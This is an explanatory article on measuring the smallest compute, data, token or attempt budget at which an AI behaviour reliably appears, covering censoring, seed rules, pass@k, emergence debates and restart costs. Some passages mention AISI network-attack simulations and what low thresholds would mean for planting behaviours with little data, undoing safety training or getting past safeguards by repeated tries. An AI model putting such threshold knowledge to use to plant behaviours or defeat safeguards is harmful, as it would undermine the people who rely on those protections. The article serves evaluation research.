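# Minimum-resource thresholds in AI experiments: measuring the smallest budget at which a behaviour reliably appears

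## What is a minimum-resource threshold, and how does it differ from a benchmark score?

A minimum-resource threshold is the smallest amount of a resource with which an AI system meets a stated standard of success. The resource can be computation, training data, money or the number of tries. Most tests of AI systems instead fix the amount of resources and measure performance. Evaluators run each system on a benchmark, which is a standard set of tasks with a marking scheme, and publish its score.

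The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has published both fixed-budget scores and a threshold for "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a corporate network that it built. AISI estimates that the attack's 32 steps would take a human expert about 20 hours. For the scores, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), AISI gave the leading models up to 100 million tokens per run (a token is a unit of text, about a short word, that a language model reads and writes) and counted the steps they completed. Anthropic's Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, and the next best model averaged 16. The threshold appears in *More compute, more capability* (2026), where AISI reported that no model it tested could finish the attack with a budget below 30 million tokens. At 10 million tokens, every model would have failed to finish, and a tester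 could not have told from the failures alone whether a model lacked the skill or ran out of budget.

A minimum-resource threshold is an experimental measurement, which can be wrong, whereas a legal compute threshold is a limit that lawmakers choose. For example, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposes a ban on training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps), which Ruiloba Portilla (2026) examines in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*.

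### The score curve and the two cuts

Minimum-resource thresholds and benchmark scores both come from the score curve, s(x), which gives the score on a task as a function of x, the amount of the resource used. Tom Cunningham uses this notation in a July 2026 note for METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI agents (models that use tools to work through a task in many steps).

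On a graph with the resource along the bottom and the score up the side, a fixed-budget score is a vertical cut: pick a budget, go up to the curve and read off the height. A threshold is a horizontal cut. Pick a target score t, go across until the curve reaches that height, and read off the resource below:

x\*(t) = the smallest x for which s(x) ≥ t

The target is the simplest form of success criterion, the rule that decides whether a behaviour counts as present at a given budget.

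Here are invented success rates for two models on the same set of tasks. Assume that both curves rise all the way.

| Budget per task (tokens) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 20% | 5% |
| 1 million | 40% | 25% |
| 10 million | 50% | 60% |
| 100 million | 60% | 80% |

At a fixed budget of 1 million tokens, Model A scores 40% and Model B scores 25%, so Model A ranks first. Model B ranks first if the models are compared by how many tokens they need to reach 60%, because it needs 10 million and Model A needs 100 million. Both rankings are correct. The models' score curves cross somewhere between 1 million and 10 million tokens, so the ranking depends on whether the chosen budget or target is below or above the crossing. A target of 20% would put Model A first, and a fixed budget of 100 million tokens would put Model B first. If one model's curve were higher throughout, every budget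 and target would give the same ranking.

Such crossings are common in practice. METR (2026) compared agents with human programmers on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in the least time. According to METR, today's agents usually get more than humans out of a small budget and less out of a large one. It calls the budget at which the two curves meet the agent's expenditure horizon. Algorithms that search for good solutions by trial and error behave similarly. *Fixed-Target Runtime Analysis* (Buzdalov, Doerr and colleagues, 2021) cites proofs about one family, artificial immune systems, which typically take longer than evolutionary algorithms to find the best solution but beat them when the budget is small.

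Published score curves often use a logarithmic resource axis, where each equal step multiplies the budget, as each row of the table does. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* points out that such charts look like healthy, steady progress until the reader notices the axis. Model A needs 9 million extra tokens to climb from 40% to 50%, and 90 million more to reach 60%. A curve this shallow also makes thresholds imprecise. If Model A's curve is a straight line on the logarithmic axis between the last two rows, an error of five percentage points in the measured score changes its 55% threshold by a factor of about three.

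s(x) is also ambiguous, because an experimenter can measure it either by recording the score as spending rises during one long run or by starting separate runs with different budgets. Cunningham points out that the two methods agree only if the agent's behaviour does not depend on how much budget it expects to have. A person with a week plans differently from a person with a day, but Cunningham thinks it is unclear how large this effect is for agents.

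### Which resource goes on the axis

The choice of resource decides what a threshold says about safety. For a harmful behaviour a low threshold is the bad news.

| Resource | What the threshold measures | What a low value would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute, in floating-point operations | The smallest training run that produces a capability | Many organisations could build a model with it, and oversight of only the largest runs would miss them |
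| Training examples | The fewest examples that instil or restore a behaviour | An attacker could plant the behaviour with a little text, or undo safety training with a little more training |
| Attempts | The number of tries needed to get a success | A persistent user could get past a safeguard, and a rare failure would soon turn up in wide use |
| Tokens | The work a trained model must do on one task | A short session without supervision would be enough to do harm |
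| Money | The cheapest way to reach the target | Criminals with small budgets could afford what otherwise only states could |
| Human hours | The human labour that the result requires | Lack of skill or patience would stop few people |

These resources trade off against one another. Ruiloba Portilla looked at how many tokens models needed to score 70% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The best models trained with around 10²⁵ operations needed 111,300 tokens, while the best trained with around 10²⁴ needed 1.6 million, about 14 times as many. The two groups differ in more than training compute, so the factor is rough. Still, a threshold in tokens holds only for a given model, and a threshold in training compute holds only for a given allowance of tokens.

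Researchers also need to choose the budget's unit carefully. Optimisation researchers have long had to choose between counting computing time, which varies with the hardware and programming language, and counting the candidate solutions an algorithm evaluates, which may take different amounts of computation. *Benchmarking in Optimization* (Bartz-Beielstein, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) recommends reporting both. AI researchers face much the same choice between tokens and money. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) notes that reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering, can be cheaper per token and still cost more to run. A threshold measured in money can also fall when the seller cuts its prices, even if the model hasn't changed.

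A budget measured in money can include every kind of resource. In METR's speedrun trials, computing time for the agents' experiments made up roughly 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs, which a token count would have left out. Human effort can also be measured in money, though less exactly. Interviews with two prolific contributors to the speedrun implied that each 1% gain in speed took about 16 hours of work, or $2,400 at $150 an hour, but METR regards that estimate as highly uncertain.

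### The case for fixing the target

In *COCO*, Hansen, Auger and colleagues (2016) explain how to assess algorithms on COCO, a platform for comparing optimisation methods. They make a general argument for the horizontal cut, which counts the evaluations an algorithm needs to reach a target quality. These counts have a true zero, so the ratio of two counts has a plain meaning, for example that one algorithm is seven times faster than another at solving a problem. Ratios of quality at a fixed budget have no such plain meaning. If one algorithm reaches half the error of another, nobody can say in general how much harder the smaller error was to reach, because that depends on the problem, on how the experimenter defined quality, and even on which two values are compared.

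In the invented table, the size of Model A's lead at 1 million tokens depends on how the results are expressed. Its success rate is 1.6 times Model B's, its failure rate is lower by a factor of 1.25 (60% against 75%), and its ratio of successes to failures is twice as high. Each model's threshold stays the same under all three measures, because a 60% success rate is the same target as a 40% failure rate. Model B still needs a tenth as many tokens as Model A. Hansen and colleagues make the general point that rescaling a quality measure without changing the order of its values only requires a fixed-target analysis to move its target to match.

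AI developers also make fixed-target claims. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) reported that the cost of scoring 87% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract puzzles, had fallen by a factor of roughly 390 in the year since the company's o3-preview model achieved that score. This is easier to grasp than a gain of a few percentage points, but it compares one result from each model rather than full curves of score against cost. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5%, so its cost of reaching exactly 87% may be even lower.

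The argument is somewhat weaker for AI benchmarks than for abstract optimisation problems. A success rate is less arbitrary than the value of a mathematical function, because doubling it means solving twice as many tasks, although it reveals little about how much harder the extra tasks were. A ratio of thresholds also depends on the chosen target. Gundlach and colleagues applied both cuts to prices and scores from April 2024 to November 2025. On the horizontal cut, the price of a given score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year among the most cost-efficient models. But when they split GPQA-Diamond into score bands, the price fell 31-fold a year in the highest band and only 1.7-fold in the lowest. On the vertical cut, with the cost of running the benchmark held constant, GPQA-Diamond scores improved at about half the pace of the overall trend. The horizontal figures suit a buyer who wants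 to know when today's best performance will become cheap, while the vertical one suits a buyer with a fixed budget who wants to know how much better next year's models will be.

### When a cut gives no number

If a run ends without reaching the target, the experimenter learns only that the threshold is above the amount of the resource used. Such a threshold is called censored. In the invented table, Model A's threshold for 80% is "more than 100 million tokens". Recording it as 100 million, or leaving Model A out of the comparison, would make Model A look better than it is.

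In AISI's attack simulations, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete "The Last Ones", succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Several earlier models had failed, so their thresholds are known only to exceed 100 million tokens. Mythos Preview failed at a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which concerns industrial control systems. A month later, Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version had solved it in 3 of 10 attempts. The newer version therefore has a finite threshold for at least occasional success, while the older version's threshold is still censored because nobody has shown what it would do with more tokens.

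When a run misses the target, Hansen and colleagues suggest running the algorithm for longer or using the final score, which then supports only a ranking. They also combine failed and successful runs to estimate the expected resources needed to reach the target with restarts. Other conventions can give very different averages. Suppose that three runs reach the target at 10 million tokens and a fourth fails at a limit of 100 million. *Towards Dynamic Algorithm Selection for Numerical Black-Box Optimization* (2020) treats a failed run's resource use as infinite, which makes the plain average infinite too. A common penalty rule that Bartz-Beielstein and colleagues describe counts each failure as ten times the limit, which gives an average of 257.5 million. Dropping the failure gives 10 million. Bartz-Beielstein and colleagues see an advantage in the vertical cut, which compares scores at a fixed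 budget, because every real computation has a limited budget and a score at that budget always exists.

A benchmark score may tell the reader little when the budget is so generous that every entrant solves everything, because the scores bunch at the top and the better system's lead disappears. AISI found that without a cap of 2.5 million tokens, models succeeded at its cyber tasks so often that it could not calculate their time horizons, meaning the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. Lowering the cap restores the differences between models but understates what all of them can do. Hansen and colleagues recommend setting a final target and recording when each entrant reaches it, which amounts to measuring a threshold instead of a score at a fixed budget.

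### Thresholds among other measures

Cunningham's note sorts measures of capability by which feature of the curve of score against expenditure they describe. "Score at fixed expenditure" is the ordinary benchmark result. "Score at practical plateau" is the score at which the curve becomes nearly flat, and it is undefined if the curve never flattens. "Expenditure at fixed score" is the minimum-resource threshold. He also lists the slope of the curve, which is how much the score rises with further expenditure, and the score minus the expenditure, with each weighted by how much the user values it.

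Other measures also need a second curve, for humans. The simplest is the human cost of reaching a target divided by the agent's cost, which is a ratio of two thresholds. This ratio still works when agents beat humans at every budget, whereas the expenditure horizon has no finite value in that case.

Cunningham does not recommend one measure for all purposes. If the curve flattens early, he regards the plain score at a reasonable budget as sufficient. Where scores keep climbing, a single number leaves out too much, and Brown proposes in *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute* that evaluators publish performance against compute instead. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* similarly plots score against cost per task and connects each model's points across different levels of reasoning effort. Within the range of costs plotted, a reader can find the score at a given cost or the cost of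 reaching a given score.

Cunningham's main warning about thresholds is that the budget needed to reach a fixed score is finite only if the model can reach that score at all. A censored result doesn't show whether twice the budget would be enough or no budget would be. The shape of the curve gives some evidence. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, AISI found that every model levelled off within its usual budget, so a target well above that level is probably out of reach for those models however many tokens they get. The warning also applies to comparisons between generations of models. If each new model did the same work with a constant fraction of the old budget, its whole curve would shift left on a logarithmic axis, and one ratio of thresholds would describe the improvement at every target. Cunningham sees some reason to think that new models instead reach scores that their predecessors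 could hardly have reached with any budget. The old model has no finite threshold for those scores, so there is no ratio to report.

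## When does a behaviour count as reliably present?

Runs with the same budget x can produce different scores, so s(x) has no single value and a threshold can't simply be defined as the smallest x for which s(x) ≥ t. Scores vary because a language model samples each token partly at random, and a training run starts from random values and goes through its data in random order. Experimenters control this randomness with a number called the seed, and repeat an experiment with different seeds to estimate p(x), the probability that a run with a new seed succeeds at budget x.

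A success criterion needs a pass mark for each run and a rule for how many runs, each with a different seed, must meet it, and the threshold depends on both.

### How the rule over seeds sets the threshold

An invented agent has odds of success (successes per failure) equal to the square of its budget in millions of tokens. It succeeds in 5% of runs at 230,000 tokens, 50% at 1 million, 80% at 2 million, 90% at 3 million and 99% at 10 million. The table applies four rules to this agent. Whether the agent passes a rule depends partly on chance, so the last column gives the budget at which it passes half the time.

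| Rule over seeds | Chance of passing | Success rate needed to pass half the time | Threshold for the invented agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of 15 runs succeeds | 1 − (1 − p)¹⁵ | 4.5% | 220,000 tokens |
| The median run succeeds | Chance that more than half of an odd number of runs succeed | 50% | 1 million |
| All of 3 runs succeed | p³ | 79% | 2 million |
| At least 90% reliability with 95% confidence (29 successes in 29 runs) | p²⁹ | 97.6% | 6.4 million |

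The strictest rule gives a threshold about 30 times as high as the loosest, for the same agent on the same task.

A pass under the best-of-15 rule is weak evidence of reliability. A behaviour with a 5% chance of appearing in each run passes 54% of the time, so two laboratories running the same test would get different results about half the time. Even if the rule requires three successes in three runs, a behaviour that fails in one run out of five still passes 51% of the time.

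The figure of 29 is the smallest number of runs for which a system with a true reliability of exactly 90% has less than a 5% chance of passing by luck. Such a system would succeed 28 times in a row 5.2% of the time and 29 times in a row 4.7% of the time. A single failure raises the requirement to 46 runs. METR mentions counting reliability in "nines", because going from 95% to 100% can be worth far more to a user than going from 40% to 45%. Demonstrating 99% reliability takes 299 successes without a failure, and demonstrating 99.9% takes 2,995.

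Such a test guards against false passes but produces many false failures. The invented agent reaches 90% reliability at 3 million tokens, but at that budget it fails the 29-run test 95 times in 100. Even a system that is 99% reliable fails about one time in four. An experimenter who can do more runs may allow some failures, which brings the measured threshold closer to the true one. With 46 runs and one failure allowed, the invented agent passes half the time at 5.2 million tokens, rather than the 6.4 million needed with the 29-run test. Small samples are just as unreliable at low success rates. Hansen and colleagues warn that 4 successes in 15 runs do not differ significantly, at the 5% level, from none in 15.

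The right rule depends on whether a failed attempt can be repeated. An attacker who can keep trying needs only one success, so a tester looking for danger should prefer a rule that counts a behaviour as present if it appears at least once. A test that requires success in all 29 runs would almost always report a behaviour as not reliably present at a budget where it appears in eight runs out of ten. A company that wants to leave an agent unsupervised needs it to succeed nearly every time, and a developer who can afford to train only one model gets a single draw from the distribution of training outcomes.

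The ranking of current agents depends on whether they must solve a task once or on every attempt. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) gave each model 20 attempts at each of 507 tasks modelled on business workflows. Kimi-K3 solved the most tasks at least once (93.89%) but scored only 17.60% on the measure that requires all 20 attempts to succeed. Claude Opus 5 led on that measure with 47.53%. GPT-6 Astra came second on it but fifth on average success per attempt. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) interprets a wide gap between solving tasks at least once and solving them every time as a sign that success depends heavily on chance exploration.

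AI researchers write the "at least one of k" rate as pass@k and the "all k" rate as pass^k. A tester can estimate pass@k from N existing runs. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) gives the standard estimator, which is the share of all groups of k runs, drawn from the N, that contain at least one success. With 3 successes in 20 runs, 60% of all groups of five contain a success. Putting the observed 15% rate into 1 − (1 − p)⁵ would give 56%, and estimates made this way are too low on average. According to the same paper, pass@k describes repeated sampling from the present model, and neither predicts nor limits what the model could do after further training.

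### When training runs split into two groups

Repeating a measurement of a threshold in model size or training data requires a whole new training run, and most published scaling curves use one run per size. To see how results vary between runs, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained many small transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, that differed only in their random seed at each model size. In one task, models trained on sums of up to 35 digits had to add 40-digit numbers, with 200 seeds per size. A second task, counting upwards from one number to another, had 250 seeds per size.

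At many sizes the results fell into two groups, with some models generalising well to the longer problems and others hardly at all. As size increased, the most common result jumped from the low group to the high one. The share of runs that exceeded 20% accuracy and the average accuracy of those runs both rose gradually, except at the step from two layers to three, where highly accurate runs first appeared. In models of a fixed depth, highly accurate runs first appeared at two attention heads per layer (a head is a unit that selects which earlier tokens to use).

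Zhao and colleagues regard the smallest size at which at least one of 200 seeds succeeded as the minimum capacity for the task. That is well below the size at which most seeds succeeded, so a rule based on the median run would give a larger threshold. Someone who trained a single model per size could find either threshold or one in between.

The shape of a single-seed curve also depends on chance. On the counting task, accuracy jumped suddenly with model size for seed 93 but rose in a nearly straight line for seed 205. As Zhao and colleagues note, sharing a seed gives models of different sizes nothing in common, so each point on a curve is a separate random draw. Suppose the share of successful runs is 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% at four increasing sizes. Slightly more than half of single-seed curves would then show one clean jump from failure to success, at any of three places, and more than a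 third would drop from success to failure at some point.

Larger language models gave a similar picture, although training them from scratch with many seeds would have cost too much. The experimenters took Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters (adjustable numbers), replaced its last attention layer and its output layer with random values, and trained it further on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. They did this with 80 seeds per mixture:

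- With 5% MMLU data, most models scored near zero because they did not answer in the multiple-choice format.
- With 10%, one group stayed near zero and another scored 25% or more, 25% being the result of guessing.
- Above 20%, all 80 models scored around 25% or better.

The split at 10% therefore mostly separates models that learned the answer format from models that didn't, and is less informative about academic knowledge. It is still a clear case of a data threshold that depends on the rule for judging results across seeds.

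Zhao and colleagues trained small models to turn English statements into questions, which the models could do either by the correct rule of syntax or by a shortcut that works on simple sentences. Adding more sentences that favour the correct rule led models to learn it in more runs, but in some runs they still learned the shortcut even when all the adjustable training data favoured the correct rule. Under strict criteria such as success in every run, the experiment therefore found no data threshold within the tested range.

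A larger budget can also make success less likely. On the counting task, average accuracy fell and then rose as the models became wider. Among runs that reached at least 50% accuracy, the average kept improving, and the dip came entirely from a smaller share of runs reaching that level. A model may therefore fail the criterion even though a smaller one meets it.

Models trained in the ordinary way on natural text also vary by seed. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied the Pythia models, which have ten published training runs at each size. Some seeds of the smaller models never succeeded at continuing a repeated sequence, while all ten did at 160 million and at 410 million parameters. Successful seeds learned the skill at very different points in training, earlier on average in larger models. Ten successes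 out of ten show only that the true success rate is above 74%, with 95% confidence.

Baherwani and colleagues also found a likely reason for the split. The skill appeared when several attention heads learned which parts of the earlier text to attend to. When the researchers copied those attention patterns into a version of the model saved just before it acquired the skill, they recovered most of the missing performance. Training improves performance little until the heads learn these patterns, which would explain why so few runs end with intermediate performance.

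### Pass marks and apparent jumps

An older explanation for sudden jumps is that the pass mark creates them. In 2022 Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities", which are absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, so researchers could not predict them by extrapolating from the smaller models. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many such jumps come from how researchers score the answers.

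Their argument starts from the chance q that a model gets one token right. If the answer has L tokens and the test accepts only an exact match, the chance of passing is about q^L. For a five-token answer, a steady improvement in q gives these results:

| Chance that each token is right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance of an exact match |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5 | 3% |
| 70% | 1.5 | 17% |
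| 90% | 0.5 | 59% |

The number of errors falls by the same amount at each step, but the exact-match score stays low and then shoots up. (The formula treats the tokens as independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues concede isn't true, though it matched the observed pattern well enough.)

Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether the choice of measure can make an ability seem to appear suddenly. They gave GPT-3 models of different sizes two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition problems. Accuracy jumped as the models got larger, but the number of wrong tokens in the same outputs fell smoothly. With more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance on accuracy, so their apparent zeros had come from tests too small to register rare successes. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two measures, exact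 match and multiple-choice grade, which both give full marks or none. When the researchers rescored the LaMDA models with the Brier score, which measures how far a model's stated probabilities are from the right answer, the jumps disappeared.

This analysis covers only how to score each model's existing outputs, so it can't show what would have happened if the developers had trained the same model again with another seed. Zhao and colleagues study that question, and they also checked whether their two groups were a product of scoring. On the addition task, they replaced exact match with a continuous measure of the model's worst error in each answer, and the groups remained. The groups also remained on MMLU when they measured the probability that the model gave to the right answer, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis of a single group (p < 0.001). Some groups of weak models were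 visible only on the continuous measure, because those models all had accuracy near zero.

An experimenter can tell the two explanations apart by rescoring the same outputs on a continuous scale. If the pass mark causes the jump, the jump should disappear. If a split between seeds causes it, the jump should remain after rescoring, but with enough seeds it should become a gradual rise in the share of successful runs as the budget increases.

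Neither scoring nor the random seed explains every reported jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports on models tested at various stages of training, using MMLU and C-Eval, a similar test in Chinese. Accuracy, the probability of the right answer and the Brier score all began to improve only once the model's error at predicting ordinary text had fallen below a certain level. A review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), concludes that scoring explains some reported jumps but not all, and that it is still unknown which jumps reflect a real change in a model's internal mechanisms. The seed explanation is hard to test for the largest models because it would take many training runs at full cost.

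A threshold exists whether the score curve jumps or climbs gradually, but this dispute affects which part of the criterion needs the most care. If some runs score near 0% and the rest near 100%, pass marks of 30% and 70% give nearly the same p(x), so the threshold depends mostly on the rule over seeds. If all runs improve together, the pass mark matters much more than the seed rule. For example, a 50% exact-match rate requires 50% accuracy per token if the answer is one token long, but 87% if it is five.

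### Charging for failed attempts

Rules over seeds count runs but ignore the resources each run uses. If an agent needs ten tries to succeed, the budget should include the nine failures. Researchers in several fields have developed ways to include them, all of which follow from the probability that every attempt fails. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ.

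The average number of attempts up to the first success is the sum of this expression over n = 0, 1, 2 and so on, because attempt n + 1 takes place only if the first n have failed. The sum is 1/p. At a cost of c per attempt, the expected cost of a success is

c / p

The number of attempts that gives a chance z of at least one success comes from setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 1 − z. The cost is then

c × ln(1 − z) / ln(1 − p)

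Suppose that an attempt costs $2 and succeeds 10% of the time. The expected cost of a success is $20, but a budget of $20 covers only ten attempts, which give a 65% chance of at least one success. A 99% chance requires a budget of $88, enough for 44 attempts, although someone who stops at the first success will spend about $20 on average. When the success rate per attempt is small, the budget needed for a 99% chance is about 4.6 times the expected cost.

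| Measure | Field | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Average running time | Optimisation algorithms | All evaluations, in failed and successful runs, divided by the number of successes |
| Cost of pass | Language models | c / p |
| Computational effort | Genetic programming | (i + 1) × M × ln(0.01) / ln(1 − P(i)), at the generation i that makes it smallest |
| 99% time-to-solution | Quantum annealers | t × ln(0.01) / ln(1 − p(t)), at the run time t that makes it smallest |

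Average running time accounts for failures and successes using different amounts of resources. If a run succeeds with probability p, and successes use S on average and failures F, the expected total is S + F × (1 − p)/p, since there are (1 − p)/p failures on average before the first success. In the earlier example, three runs reach a target at 10 million tokens and a fourth fails at 100 million. The average running time is 130 million tokens divided by three successes, or 43 million. Hansen and colleagues also simulate restarts to measure the spread around this average. They draw runs at random from the data, with replacement, until they draw a success, then add up the evaluations, repeating this hundreds of times. For the four runs, three quarters of such simulations end at 10 million tokens, but a 99% chance of success requires a budget of 310 million.

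Erol, El and colleagues (2025) applied the expected-cost formula to language models in *Cost-of-Pass*. The cost of pass is infinite when a model never solves a problem, so they also let a human expert do the work whenever that is cheaper. With the expert available, a problem from AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, cost $2.03 on average using OpenAI's o3-mini and $15.33 using the much cheaper Llama-3.1-8B. On two-digit addition, where every model did well, Llama was more than 20 times cheaper than o3-mini. Having models answer three or four times and take a majority vote did not reduce the lowest available cost on any of six datasets.

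Computational effort is an older measure from genetic programming, which breeds a population of computer programs over many generations until one of them solves the problem. John Koza developed it to estimate how many programs one must evaluate to find a solution with 99% probability. The estimate depends on the size of the population and the share of runs that have succeeded by each generation. *The Reliability of Confidence Intervals for Computational Effort Comparisons* (Walker, Edwards and Messom, 2007) gives an example with an unusually large amount of data, 27,755 runs of a problem in which an artificial ant follows a trail. Stopping at generation 18, by which time 8.72% of runs had succeeded, required the fewest evaluations. At that success rate, a 99% chance of finding a solution takes about 50 runs, each with 19 generations (counting from zero) of 500 programs, or 479,344 evaluations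 in all.

Few experimenters have 27,755 runs, and Christensen and Oppacher (2002), in *An Analysis of Koza's Computational Effort Statistic for Genetic Programming*, found that with the numbers of runs in common use the statistic tends to underestimate the true effort by 25% or more. Picking the lowest point on a noisy curve is risky because it is often a point where the runs happened to go well. Walker and colleagues recommend reporting an interval, calculated by putting both ends of a confidence interval for P(i) into the formula. For the $2 attempts, 3 successes in 30 tries give a success rate between about 3.5% and 26%, and so an expected cost between about $8 and $58.

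Time-to-solution applies the same 99% formula to quantum annealers, machines that solve optimisation problems by looking for the lowest-energy state of a physical system. *Demonstration of a scaling advantage for a quantum annealer over simulated annealing* (Albash and Lidar, 2017) describes a choice between one long run with a high chance of success and many short runs with a lower chance each. The same choice arises with AI agents. The invented agent needs 10 million tokens to be 99% reliable in one attempt, but three separate attempts of 2 million tokens each include at least one success 99.2% of the time and use at most 6 million tokens in total.

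### When the formulas fail

All of this assumes that attempts are independent, that somebody can recognise a success, and that each attempt stops at a sensible point.

An average success rate is misleading when tasks differ greatly in difficulty, even if attempts at each task are independent. Suppose an agent solves half of all tasks 20% of the time and the other half never. Its average rate is 10%, so the formula gives a 99% chance of at least one success in 44 attempts, but on a randomly chosen task the chance can never exceed 50%. GPT-6 Astra's results on the business tasks show this pattern strongly. It succeeded in 58.31% of attempts overall. If its chance of success had been 58.31% on every task, it would have scored about 0.002% on the all-20 measure, but it scored 46.89%. Evidently it solves many tasks nearly every time and others seldom or never.

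The remedy is to calculate the expected cost of a success for each task and then average the costs, although one very hard task can dominate the result. At $2 per attempt, tasks with success rates of 50% and 1% have expected costs of $4 and $200, which average $102, whereas the pooled success rate would suggest about $8. On one category of tasks in *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage data analysis, failures recurred when agents tried again, and 11 of 13 agents had no task that they got right on all three attempts. An attempt can also change the conditions for the next one, as when a hacker's first attempt leads the victim to change the passwords.

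Retries may be worthless if nobody can recognise a success. Erol and colleagues illustrate this with a model that picks answers at random on GPQA-Diamond. Its guesses cost almost nothing and are right a quarter of the time, so its cost of pass is $0.00021 per question. The figure for the best real model in their comparison, with expert help where that was cheaper, was $8.07. But the guesser's correct answers are useless to a person who can't tell them from its wrong ones.

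Automatic checks solve the problem only partly. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied models that keep writing programs until one passes a set of tests. Some wrong programs pass too, and trying again does nothing to make an accepted program more likely to be correct. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) gives the limit as a formula. If a checker accepts a share T of right answers and a share F of wrong ones, the share of accepted answers that are right is

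pT / (pT + (1 − p)F)

For the $2 attempts, which succeed 10% of the time, a checker that accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones leaves 69% of accepted answers right. No budget will raise that share to 99%, so a 99% target has no threshold. Checking each answer several times and taking the majority verdict can lower the share. In one worked example, 60% of the wrong answers each have a three-in-four chance of passing a check. A majority vote over many checks accepts nearly all of these, and the share of accepted answers that are right falls from 56% to 50%. Stroebl and colleagues found that when wrong answers are penalised, the best number of attempts is often below ten.

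If every attempt fails, the experimenter can set only an upper limit on the success rate p, and so only a lower limit on the expected cost of a success. The expected cost is then a form of censored threshold. For example, after 15 failures in 15 attempts, p is below 18% with 95% confidence, so at $2 per attempt a success costs at least $11 on average.

The stopping point matters because it determines how many tokens a failed attempt uses. If the invented agent always spends its full budget, the expected number of tokens per success is 4.6 million with attempts of 230,000 tokens, 2 million with attempts of 1 million, and 10.1 million with attempts of 10 million. Of these three limits, the best is to stop at 1 million and start again. *Faster Motion Planning via Restarts* (2025) summarises a classic 1993 result by Luby and colleagues. If the distribution of running times is known, restarting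 after a fixed time is optimal, and if it is unknown, a particular sequence of shorter and longer runs does well.

*Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (2026) proves that no fixed stopping point suits every agent. Restarts help when some runs hit a dead end early and never recover, and they hurt when every run makes slow, steady progress. Experiments with current models have found both patterns. *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026) measured how many solved trials each policy lost on average compared with making the better choice at each step. Muse Spark 1.2 lost 9.74 by always continuing and 0.57 by always restarting, while Claude Opus 4.8 lost 2.24 by continuing and 3.14 by restarting. In *Continue or Restart?* (2026), coding agents had 75,000 tokens per task, and after 20,000 tokens a program restarted the runs it rated least promising. Letting every run continue solved more tasks in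 all four settings.

Testers often cap runs merely to save money, which can inflate the measured threshold. Hansen and colleagues warn that when fewer than half of the runs succeed before the cap, simulated restarts probably make the algorithm look worse than it is at budgets near or above the cap. A few of the failed runs might have succeeded soon afterwards, but the calculation discards their progress and counts a new run from the beginning.

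Runs that are too long cause a different error, which Albash and Lidar found in earlier comparisons of quantum annealers with ordinary computers. Their D-Wave annealer could not run for less than 5 microseconds, so a small problem that needs only 1 microsecond still takes 5, while a large problem that needs at least 5 takes no extra time. The measured time then grows more slowly with problem size than it should, and the machine seems to have an advantage that it may not have. Albash and Lidar therefore designed problems whose best run time was above the minimum, 50 microseconds in one typical case. On these, the annealer's time-to-solution grew more slowly than that of simulated annealing, a standard method on ordinary computers, but faster than that of another ordinary program that imitates quantum annealing.

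## How is the smallest sufficient budget found?

Once an experimenter has a rule for judging a single budget, they must choose which budgets to try. A grid spaces them evenly over the whole range, but bisection usually needs far fewer. Bisection starts with a bracket, the interval between the largest budget that failed and the smallest that succeeded. It then repeatedly tests the middle of the bracket and keeps the half that contains the threshold.

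Suppose a model needs somewhere between 1,000 and 16 million training examples, and the experimenter wants to know the threshold to within 10%. On a logarithmic scale, the middle of this range is about 126,000, which is 126 times the bottom and 1/126 of the top. The range contains ln(16,000) / ln(1.1), or about 102, steps of 10%. Each test at the middle of the remaining range halves the number of steps left. Since 2⁷ is 128, seven tests are enough. At 15 training runs per test, the search takes 105 runs. A grid with the same precision needs about 100 sizes, or 1,500 runs.

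### A search with 200,000 training runs

In *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026), Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues used a form of bisection to measure how much data neural networks need to learn state tracking, which means following something as it changes step by step. In their main task, a network adds a list of numbers modulo m, as a clock adds hours modulo 12. The running total can take m values, so the task has m states.

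They define the minimal sample size N\* as the smallest number of training examples with which at least one run in a fixed set succeeds:

N\* = the smallest N for which the lowest validation loss over all the runs is at most 0.0001

Validation loss is the network's error on examples held back from training. The set has 15 runs, one for each combination of three learning rates (the size of the adjustments made during training) and five seeds. The search goes as follows:

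1. Train on the largest available set, up to 16 million examples. If all 15 runs fail, stop and record the task as not learned.
2. After a success, divide the number of examples by 1,000 and test again. Keep dividing until a size fails.
3. Test the midpoint between the largest size that failed and the smallest that succeeded, move one end of the bracket to it, and repeat.
4. Stop after at most 20 steps and report the smallest size that succeeded.

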